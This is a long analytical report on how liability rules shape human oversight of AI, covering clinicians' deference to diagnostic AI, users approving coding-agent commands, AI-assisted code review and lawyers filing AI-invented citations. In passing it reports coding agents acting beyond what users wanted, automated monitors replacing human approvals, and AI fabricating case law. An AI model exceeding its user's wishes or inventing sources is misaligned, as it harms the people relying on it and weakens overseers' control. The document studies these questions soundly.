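Di and colleagues also varied the liability rule. Human drivers took little care when the law was much stricter with the manufacturer (k = 0.2), however many driverless cars there were, and took more care when it was much stricter with humans (k = 5). The rule that minimised the combined cost of crashes and precautions was stricter with humans while driverless cars were in the minority, and stricter with the manufacturer once they made up more than half of traffic. When that rule was stricter with the manufacturer, humans were less careful than under equal treatment, but the manufacturer's extra care made up for it.

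These results come from a model that assumes people adjust their care to their expected losses, so they can't show whether real drivers do. The humans in the model drive separate cars from the automated ones, which makes them more like people who encounter an AI system than people who oversee one. Di and colleagues left out Level 2 and Level 3 cars because modelling them would require a deep understanding of how people interact with machines.

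## Do clinicians check AI advice less when someone else is liable?

Many hospitals already use AI systems like the one in the missed-tumour case, and the clinician who reads the output usually stays liable for the diagnosis. In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong AI advice anyway. No researcher seems to have compared clinicians who are liable for an AI's errors with clinicians who aren't. But evidence on how jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with an AI suggests that fear of a lawsuit can push doctors to defer to it.

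### How AI advice enters a diagnosis

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Older versions warn that two drugs interact badly. Newer ones mark suspicious areas on a scan, rank possible diagnoses or suggest a dose. A hospital can show radiologists the AI's finding before they look at a scan, or only after they have recorded their own opinion. It can also use the AI to select which scans need a second radiologist.

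Iong (2026) reports in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* that most legal experts treat such software as a tool and hold the professional responsible for the final decision. In the United States, this applies even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the software and the doctor uses it correctly. Iong adds that once a tool becomes standard, a doctor could be negligent for ignoring it. Bettelheim (2026), writing about radiology in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that American courts have set few precedents on these issues.

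Japan has a more explicit rule, declared by its health ministry in 2018, that AI is a tool to assist physicians and that the physician bears final responsibility for the diagnosis. Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, explain that the hospital may also be liable as the employer. Software provided as an online service generally doesn't count as a product under Japan's product liability law, but its vendor probably still has a duty to warn doctors about the system's limits. Ueda and colleagues doubt that the vendor can meet this duty just by writing in its terms of use that the physician makes the final judgment.

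A doctor who is responsible for a decision doesn't always have to pay for the harm it causes. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows the department's guideline and consults an AI about a patient's chest pain. The doctor has heard that the AI beats the average cardiologist, and overruling it might feel like overruling a senior colleague. The AI gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the treatment harms the patient. Holm and colleagues argue that doctors in this position are usually not negligent, which would leave many patients without compensation. If they are right, a doctor's liability share, α, can fall towards zero because the AI has become good enough to trust, even if no law moves the loss to the vendor.

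### Following wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on wrong medical AI advice, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the percentage of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

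| Radiologists | AI's rating was right | AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, so it overstates the harm. The AI was also wrong far more often than a product that hospitals would buy. Still, all three groups had the same reason to be careful, and the most experienced readers resisted wrong advice about twice as often as the beginners, so skill explains the difference more easily than motivation does.

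Another simulation, with 223 health professionals, avoids the first problem because it also measured accuracy without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct advice made participants far more likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify, and that showing the AI's reasons sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

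Language models can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only sound advice, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

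Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half of the physicians had access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model must have passed over much of what it got right. Today's models are much stronger, so failing to use their advice would probably do more harm now.

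*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of this kind use written cases instead of live consultations. One trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the appointment with those of doctors whose patients hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes didn't differ significantly on diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against doctors simply adopting whatever a model writes, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

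None of the simulated cases could lead to a lawsuit, so participants may have been less careful than they are at work, where they are liable, or they may have behaved the same way. The experiments therefore show that clinicians can miss an AI's errors even when liability doesn't change, but not how many more they would miss if the vendor were liable instead.

### After the AI is switched off

Routine use of AI may also affect how well clinicians work without it. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

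All the doctors were experienced, and nothing suggests that their liability changed. The drop fits Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they stop practising, although the doctors might instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients who had ordinary colonoscopies in the second period may have differed from those in the first.

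If the effect is real, doctors who have come to rely on the AI will miss more adenomas without it, even when they are fully liable and trying hard.

### Less reading, more cancers found

It is sometimes safe for clinicians to check less. In 2021 and 2022, MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the ordinary method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results.

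| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed later, between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant. The difference in the second row could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a rise of more than a fifth. Radiologists did 44% less reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

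MASAI reduced reading work by assigning fewer readers to some mammograms, which is different from each reader paying less attention. The AI also directed the second readers to particular scans. An overseer who relaxes because a vendor will pay has no such guide, and may relax just as much on difficult scans as on easy ones. MASAI didn't measure how attentive the radiologists were, and both groups worked under the same liability rules.

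But those rules are unusual. Sweden compensates injured patients without requiring proof of fault, so both groups achieved these results in a system that relies much less on lawsuits than the American one. Nobody has repeated the trial in a country where patients sue more, so it doesn't show that lawsuits are useless.

### What jurors hold against a radiologist

Doctors who fear a lawsuit have to guess how a court would see their use of AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University gave more than 1,300 mock jurors (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025) imaginary malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the case of a brain bleed and 78.7% in the case of lung cancer. Bettelheim reports that both figures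 were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

In a second experiment, published in March 2026, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overrode the AI's warning and missed the brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the warning. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after the warning. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had fallen short of their duty, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice.

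Liability can therefore reward radiologists for how they work as well as for a correct diagnosis. Suppose these percentages were a radiologist's chances of losing a $1 million case. A second look would cut the expected loss from $750,000 to $530,000, even if it revealed nothing. A radiologist who bore the whole loss would save $220,000 per lawsuit, one with an α of 0.1 would save $22,000, and one whose vendor paid for everything would save nothing. Most real cases settle, and real juries deliberate, so these sums only illustrate the incentive.

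Fear of liability can also make a doctor follow an AI against their own judgment. Suppose an AI flags a scan and the radiologist is 99.99% sure that the alarm is false. If a missed tumour would cause $1 million of harm, the expected harm from ignoring the alarm is $100. A follow-up scan costs $500, so it isn't worth doing. But the patient or their insurer pays the $500, while a fully liable radiologist would bear the $100, so the radiologist orders the scan. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that disagreeing with the AI and being wrong "will be used against you", and that patients suffer the resulting anxiety and extra tests. Moving liability to the vendor would weaken this pressure, so some of the deference that people blame on complacency might decrease.

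Radiologists have less legal reason to look again at a scan when the AI has marked it clear, as in the missed-tumour case. A radiologist who agrees with the AI can point to its opinion in court, and mock jurors were more lenient in such cases. It is also not known whether reading a scan twice would protect a radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI missed too (AJMC, 2026).

A German and American experiment shows that agreeing with an AI can help a doctor whose treatment causes harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told 2,808 people about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was,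 from 1 to 7.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The first and last rows are the most useful comparison, because the doctor gave the standard dose in both. American and German adults thought giving that dose was less reasonable when the AI had advised against it. Among German doctors, whom German courts rely on as expert witnesses, the difference was small enough to be chance. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which put the same case to 2,000 people.

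These experiments measured opinions about doctors in a story, and all the differences were less than one point on the scale. The researchers didn't test whether real doctors defer more because they expect such opinions.

### What clinicians believe about their own liability

Interviews suggest that doctors worry about being liable if they override an AI. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors in the American Midwest in 2022. One imagined an AI that flags a patient as a suicide risk. The doctor talks to the patient and judges that there is no immediate danger, but the patient then dies. The interviewee wondered whether ignoring the warning would create liability. The mock jurors later judged a close parallel to this situation harshly.

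For *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?* (2023), Huang, George and colleagues interviewed 30 doctors in India and 15 in Singapore about an AI that would recommend antibiotics. Most thought they would stay liable because they made the final decision. Others thought the hospital should take responsibility if it made the tool mandatory. A resident in Singapore said that doctors who can override the advice remain responsible for following it.

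Doctors in both countries also expected a mandatory tool to encourage over-reliance. They mainly worried that colleagues would stop reasoning for themselves and that trainees would never learn to. Huang and colleagues don't report anyone saying they would check less because the hospital would pay, though people may not admit to that in an interview. A mandate also changes more than liability, because it makes doctors see the advice every time and may signal that the hospital trusts it.

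Clinicians disagree about who should answer for an AI's errors. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys and found that 132 of 275 respondents were concerned about accountability for misdiagnosis, though the share ranged from 12% to 85% across the surveys.

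The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, has a framework for medical AI that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance.

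If some states adopted such a shield and others didn't, researchers could collect some of the missing evidence. They could compare how often radiologists in each group overrode the same AI, how long they spent on each scan and how many cancers their patients later turned out to have.

### Vendors that accept liability

A few vendors of medical AI already accept liability. Digital Diagnostics sells a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA allowed the system to give a result without a specialist interpreting the image. The company takes responsibility for wrong results when clinics use the system as instructed.

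That makes the system as poor a test of moral hazard as Mercedes's Drive Pilot. Primary care clinics buy it because their staff can't diagnose the disease from a photograph. The staff weren't checking its results anyway, so vendor liability couldn't make them check less. Staff still have to take usable photographs and refer patients who test positive. Comparing how well clinics did these tasks with and without the vendor's promise would be more informative.

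Iong would keep clinicians liable for AI that assists them and put more of the liability on organisations as the AI becomes more autonomous. For fully autonomous systems, the main candidates for liability are the developer, under product liability, and the hospital, which would be liable for the AI much as it is for its staff. A liable hospital would have a reason to test and monitor the system, but it might also decide not to use it.

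### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues propose paying injured patients without first deciding who was to blame. A patient harmed after a doctor followed wrong AI advice would only have to show that the outcome was unexpected and harmful. They wouldn't need to find the flaw in the software or prove that another doctor would have noticed it. The state and the companies that design or make medical AI could pay into a fund. The fund could try to recover money from a developer whose design or manufacturing had caused the harm.

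Since 1974, New Zealand has run a broader scheme that covers all personal injuries. People who receive its payments can't sue for damages. A reform in 1992 required patients to show medical error, but the government dropped that requirement in 2005. Holm and colleagues report that the reforms gave more people access to compensation and raised its cost.

Critics object that a no-fault scheme deters carelessness less. Most research on no-fault car insurance supports that worry, but the studies of military doctors' immunity found no measurable harm to patients. Supporters reply that clinicians report errors more readily when a report can't lead to a lawsuit against them. More reporting could matter a great deal for AI, because a vendor that learns of a repeated error can correct it for every hospital.

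The fund's source of money would determine who still has a reason to prevent errors. If it recovered its payments only from developers, α would be zero for the radiologist and the hospital, just as under full vendor liability. Holm and colleagues suggest an exception in which the fund's staff could advise the patient to bring an ordinary negligence claim if following the AI was a clear breach of the doctor's duty. A radiologist who approved scans without opening them would then still risk a lawsuit, while one who looked properly and missed a faint tumour would not.

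## What changes when the AI is highly capable

Most research so far concerns systems that give one answer at a time, such as a reading of a scan. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and may work for hours before anyone looks at the result. People already supervise agents in software, law and research. Liability may influence these supervisors less than it influences a doctor checking a single prediction.

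### A tenth of the errors

In the running example, raising the AI's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts a fully liable doctor's effort from 0.25 to 0.025. Removing 90% of the doctor's liability while keeping the AI's accuracy at 0.90 would have the same effect, because effort is proportional to both the error rate and the liability share.

| Situation | Effort | Expected harm | Cost of effort | Total cost |
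|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.90, full liability | 0.25 | 8.75 | 0.625 | 9.375 |
| Accuracy 0.90, a tenth of the liability | 0.025 | 9.875 | 0.006 | 9.881 |
| Accuracy 0.99, full liability | 0.025 | 0.988 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| Accuracy 0.99, but effort stays at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1.5 |

The doctors in the second and third rows check equally little, so a hospital that measured only effort couldn't tell them apart. But the second doctor should check more, because going back to an effort of 0.25 would cost about 0.62 and prevent 1.125 of harm. For the third doctor, the same extra effort would prevent only about 0.11 of harm, so it isn't worth making.

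It is therefore efficient for doctors to check a better AI less if an error still does the same amount of harm and they know how accurate the AI is. The second condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. Suppose doctors overrate an AI by 0.9 percentage points. If it is really 90% accurate, they expect errors in 9.1% of cases instead of 10%, and their effort falls by 9%. If it is really 99% accurate, they expect errors in 0.1% of cases instead of 1%, and their effort falls by 90%. Obidzinski and Oytana make the same general point that the distortion depends on the size of the mistake relative to the errors that remain, so a large overestimate distorts effort most when the AI is very reliable.

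A user who has watched an agent succeed at dozens of short tasks could easily overrate it on a long one. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, if errors are independent and it never corrects them. Real agents correct some of their errors, so the true figure varies from task to task.

### Losses larger than the overseer can pay

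The other condition fails when people give a better AI more important work. Suppose the 99% accurate AI moves to a task where an error does 10,000 of harm instead of 100. Each unit of effort now prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50 of expected harm. The marginal cost of effort is only 20 even at the maximum effort of 1, so the overseer should check as hard as possible.

But suppose the overseer owns only 500. A court can't take more than that, so a fully liable overseer acts as if an error did 500 of harm. The benefit they see is 0.01 × 0.5 × 500 = 2.5 per unit of effort, and they choose an effort of 0.125.

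| Effort | Expected harm | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (efficient) | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.125 (full liability, can pay 500) | 93.75 | 0.16 | 93.9 |
| 0 (no liability) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Making the user fully liable saves only about 6 of the 40 units that proper checking would save. This overseer cannot pay most of the loss, and liability alone would produce full effort only if the overseer could pay at least 4,000. User liability is therefore least effective when the potential harm is greatest. For the same reason, moving the loss to the vendor would reduce vigilance in such cases by less than the size of the potential harm suggests.

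Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the user and the vendor can both pay in full, but they note Hay and Spier's finding that manufacturers may need to bear part of the loss when users can't. A large employer could pay far more than 500, so the problem is worst for individuals and small firms. Some harms would also exceed what a vendor could pay, which would leave the vendor's incentive too weak as well.

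### Errors the overseer can't see

The calculations so far assume that an overseer who looks closely enough can recognise any error. In the version of the model where a check exposes the AI's mistakes, a fully liable overseer of a 90% accurate AI makes an effort of 0.5 and catches half the errors. If the overseer can recognise only a fifth of the errors, however closely they look, each unit of effort is worth a fifth as much, so they reduce their effort to 0.1. They then catch 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the errors.

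An overseer in this position contributes little under any liability rule. Tripling the penalty would raise effort to 0.3 and the share of errors caught to 6%, and even full effort would miss 80% of errors. Removing liability would stop the checking but increase missed errors by only 2%.

The position is common in software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 more. Forty percent of respondents said that subtly incorrect code had become more common since AI began writing code, while 26% said it had become less common. Such code may pass its tests and fix the intended problem, but damage something that only a specialist would think to check. One developer described an AI-written fix that worked but broke the way nearly everyone viewed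 their email. The team noticed only after accepting the fix.

Scientists could face the same difficulty if an agent analysed their data with a method they didn't know. They could repeat the analysis or ask a specialist, but reading the agent's report more slowly wouldn't help much. Product design also affects how much an overseer can see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) compared ways of showing users what an agent had done, and found that some helped users find errors more often than others. The vendor chooses that design, so supporters of vendor liability have a good argument that pressure on the vendor could make each minute of checking more useful.

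### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents provide unusually detailed data on oversight because the software can record what users approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users to approve commands and file changes by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

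If only 3% of requests deserved refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure missed errors directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and swap one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

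The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so mistakes had few consequences for them, and their low refusal rate doesn't show what liable users would do. The drop in that rate during the session is more informative because the stakes didn't change. It resembles the decline Mackworth measured in people watching a clock, but it may also reflect differences between the testers who saw the command late and those who saw it early.

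People working on real projects have much more at stake, and vendors' standard terms leave most of the cost of errors with the customer. Many still switch off the checks. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. OpenAI researchers report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) that a sizable minority of internal users let the company's coding agent run any command beginning with "python". They also say that users approve commands they don't fully understand, because of fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

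Both companies published these figures while promoting an automated check to replace most human approvals, so they had an interest in making human approval look weak. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but its performance on real mistakes is less certain. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. The company still recommends that people review actions when the agent changes important infrastructure.

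People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

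That is plausible, but interruptions don't always reflect vigilance. About a third were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who approves each step also has less need to interrupt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study, proposes the untested hypothesis that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it when needed review its approval requests less closely.

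People pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Claude Code's users refused only 3% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. This fits an argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), who imagine an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's emails an hour. Approving every reply would make the agent pointless, while looking for patterns afterwards would be too late to prevent some harms. They propose that the researcher set rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the results and revise the rules.

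Baum and colleagues would hold the researcher morally answerable for what the agent does even when the researcher is not at fault, which isn't the same as a legal duty to pay. If they are right about oversight, much of an overseer's care will go into setting limits. People set these limits once, before the agent starts, so fatigue matters less than it does for the five-hundredth approval, and liability could have more influence on how carefully they do it.

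### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software teams usually have a second person review a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

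The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Individual reviewers weren't doing less, despite these percentages. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Since there were also more reviewers, the total number of reviews with comments probably rose. Checking per change fell because the number of changes grew faster than the number of reviewers, and nothing suggests that anyone's liability changed.

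The company also saw no obvious drop in quality. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no clear rise in follow-up fixes. These rough measures would miss a security flaw nobody had discovered yet. But if many of the old reviews found little of importance, losing some of them may have done little harm.

Figures for human-only review of open-source software can mislead because people often review code alongside AI. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests and found that 61% received no review. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of all the AI-written ones and 31% of all the human-written ones. Among those that were reviewed, people reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones without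 AI, compared with 25% of the human-written ones.

About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Telling an agent to fix a failed test is a form of supervision, but it doesn't require anyone to read the code.

Other evidence suggests that people check AI-written code more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review when AI had generated the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than similar changes without the AI label, but went through no more rounds of review.

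Code reviewers are worried. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. Nearly half said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 19% said less often. Large pull requests and pressure to review faster had become more common. One interviewee said colleagues wanted their code approved rather than reviewed.

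The clearest hint of moral hazard in this survey comes from how code authors behave. About half of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often. Interviewees described colleagues who submit whatever the agent produced and leave the reviewer to find the problems. One said this left "zero responsibility on the authors". These authors avoid the effort of checking, and someone else bears much of the burden.

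The broader survey gives this explanation less support, because respondents didn't report a significant change in how often they found problems the author should have caught. The authors may also trust the agent too much. Still, if people check less because a colleague will review their work, a vendor's promise to pay for errors could have a similar effect.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

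Lawyers are a better test of full liability, because they are responsible for what they file in court even if an AI wrote it. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, typically citations of cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By April 2026 there were more than 1,300, including 800 from US courts, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. The news agency AFP reported 1,600.

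Lawyers who cite invented cases can face serious consequences even without a fine. Charlotin lists a UK immigration case from November 2025 in which a lawyer cited one invented case and misrepresented four others. The tribunal referred the lawyer to a professional regulator. Charlotin told AFP that such lawyers lose their credibility, but some still win because they were right about the law.

A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, so inability to judge the work can't explain most of the invented citations. The errors are also common enough to be worth checking for. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found invented content in 17–33% of the output of leading legal research tools. A lawyer who knew this and expected to bear the consequences would have a strong reason to check. Lawyers who didn't check may have overrated the AI, run out of time or assumed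 that nobody would notice.

The cases prove that full liability doesn't make everyone check, but they don't show how many lawyers it makes careful. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover the wider use of AI in court filings. The 1,600 failures would be a rate of 8% if people had used AI in 20,000 filings, but only 0.08% if they had used it in two million. The count also includes filings by people who aren't lawyers.

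The rise in cases doesn't show that sanctions have failed either. More people now use AI, and judges and opposing lawyers have become more likely to look for invented citations, so the number of cases could rise each year even if the error rate were falling.

Some courts are becoming more specific about what they expect. UNC Law Library describes a new rule in one American state that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Lawyers were already responsible for both, so the rule mainly specifies what to check. Doctors' care improved when states raised the legal standard, which is a reason to think such a rule could work better than a larger fine.

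### How well each position explains the evidence

None of these studies compares overseers who bear different shares of the loss. The three positions can still explain different parts of the evidence.

Supporters of user liability can point out that a bad plan wastes the user's own time, and that users reject plans far more often than individual commands. They can also point out that Anthropic built its automated check while its customers bore most of the cost of errors. In the economic model, users who bear that cost will pay more for a safer product. Convenience probably mattered too, since business customers' developers who used the automated check completed about 25% more pull requests.

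Supporters of vendor liability can reply that changing the product caught 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment, while the testers caught only 13.6%. This shows that vendors can prevent errors that users miss, but it doesn't show that vendors must be held liable before they will do so.

The view that attention is the main limit best explains why testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and why the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the work piled up. It explains less well why people who approve almost every command still reject two in five plans. They seem to have some attention left and to use it where they think it matters.

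Moving liability to the vendor would probably have little effect on routine approvals, because most users already give them little thought. Reviewing a plan or looking up a citation still depends on a person's judgment, and people can do both well if they try. If vendor liability does weaken oversight of capable agents, it is more likely to do so in these tasks.

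## Liability rules and contracts that keep a reason to check

People need a reason to check plans, citations and difficult scans carefully. Lawmakers and companies can make vendors pay for more of the harm without removing overseers' incentive to check. Because care is hard to observe, liability rules and contracts have to either use some evidence of how carefully overseers checked or leave them with part of the loss.

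### Dividing the loss by fault

In the running example, the doctor's liability share was a fixed number. Comparative fault can make it depend on how careful the doctor was, which gives a much stronger incentive. Suppose a court could see how hard the doctor had checked, and charged nothing to a doctor who made the efficient effort of 0.25 and 7% of the loss to one who made less. The careful doctor loses 0.625 per prediction in checking effort and pays no damages. A less careful doctor would expect to lose about 0.70 in damages and effort combined, so the doctor does better by being careful. Under a fixed share of 7%, the doctor would make an effort of less than 0.02.

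However, courts would have to infer effort from logs, testimony and expert opinions. If they found careful and careless doctors equally at fault, the share of liability would again be fixed in practice.

Jurors may also blame people for what the AI did. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, 36% of the mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault and had to divide the whole loss among the victim, the user and the company behind the AI. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. Often the jurors had just scaled up everyone's share proportionally, but in 27% of cases the user or victim received more than that would explain. If real jurors do the same, an overseer's share could rise because the AI behaved badly, whether or not the overseer was careless.

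A vendor's insolvency can change the shares too. The paper cites an American case in which a court raised two parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80% because a third party couldn't pay. It also describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases involving automated decisions. An individual reviewer's carelessness would presumably count towards the deployer's share.

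### Cover that depends on checking

A vendor could instead promise to pay only if the user carried out certain checks. Microsoft's copyright promise and BYD's cover for city driving already have such conditions.

In the running example, an indemnity that pays 80% of each loss cuts the doctor's total cost per prediction from 9.375 to 1.975, so the doctor would do any required check costing up to 7.4 to keep the indemnity. An effort of 0.25 costs only 0.625, so the doctor would readily agree to it if the vendor could verify it.

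But the doctor could tick a box confirming an independent reading and still make an effort of 0.05. Many of Holstein's participants similarly claimed a bonus for independent work but copied the AI's answer. A condition requiring overseers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's would be harder to fake.

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain that insurers often accept what applicants tell them and investigate only those who later make a claim. A vendor could likewise examine the logs only after an error instead of inspecting every user.

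That saves money, but it also gives the vendor a reason to look for excuses not to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that insurers may ask vague questions so that they can later accuse a policyholder of misrepresentation. A vendor that required "appropriate review" could treat almost any missed error as a breach. Users who expected this would keep checking because they would bear the loss, but the indemnity would be worth little to them.

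### Deductibles and premiums

A deductible doesn't require evidence of care. If the doctor pays the first 20 of a loss of 100, the doctor's share (α) is 0.2 and effort is 0.05.

Parra and Winter explain that a deductible is the best way to share a loss when care makes the loss less likely but doesn't affect its size. When care mainly limits the size of the loss, the best contract covers small losses in full and large ones only in part. A radiologist checking for tumours is closer to the first case. Someone supervising an AI agent is partly in the second, because stopping the agent early can limit the damage.

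A deductible also stays the same when errors become more harmful. If an error did 10,000 of harm instead of 100, a doctor with a deductible of 20 would still make an effort of 0.05, even though much more checking would be worthwhile.

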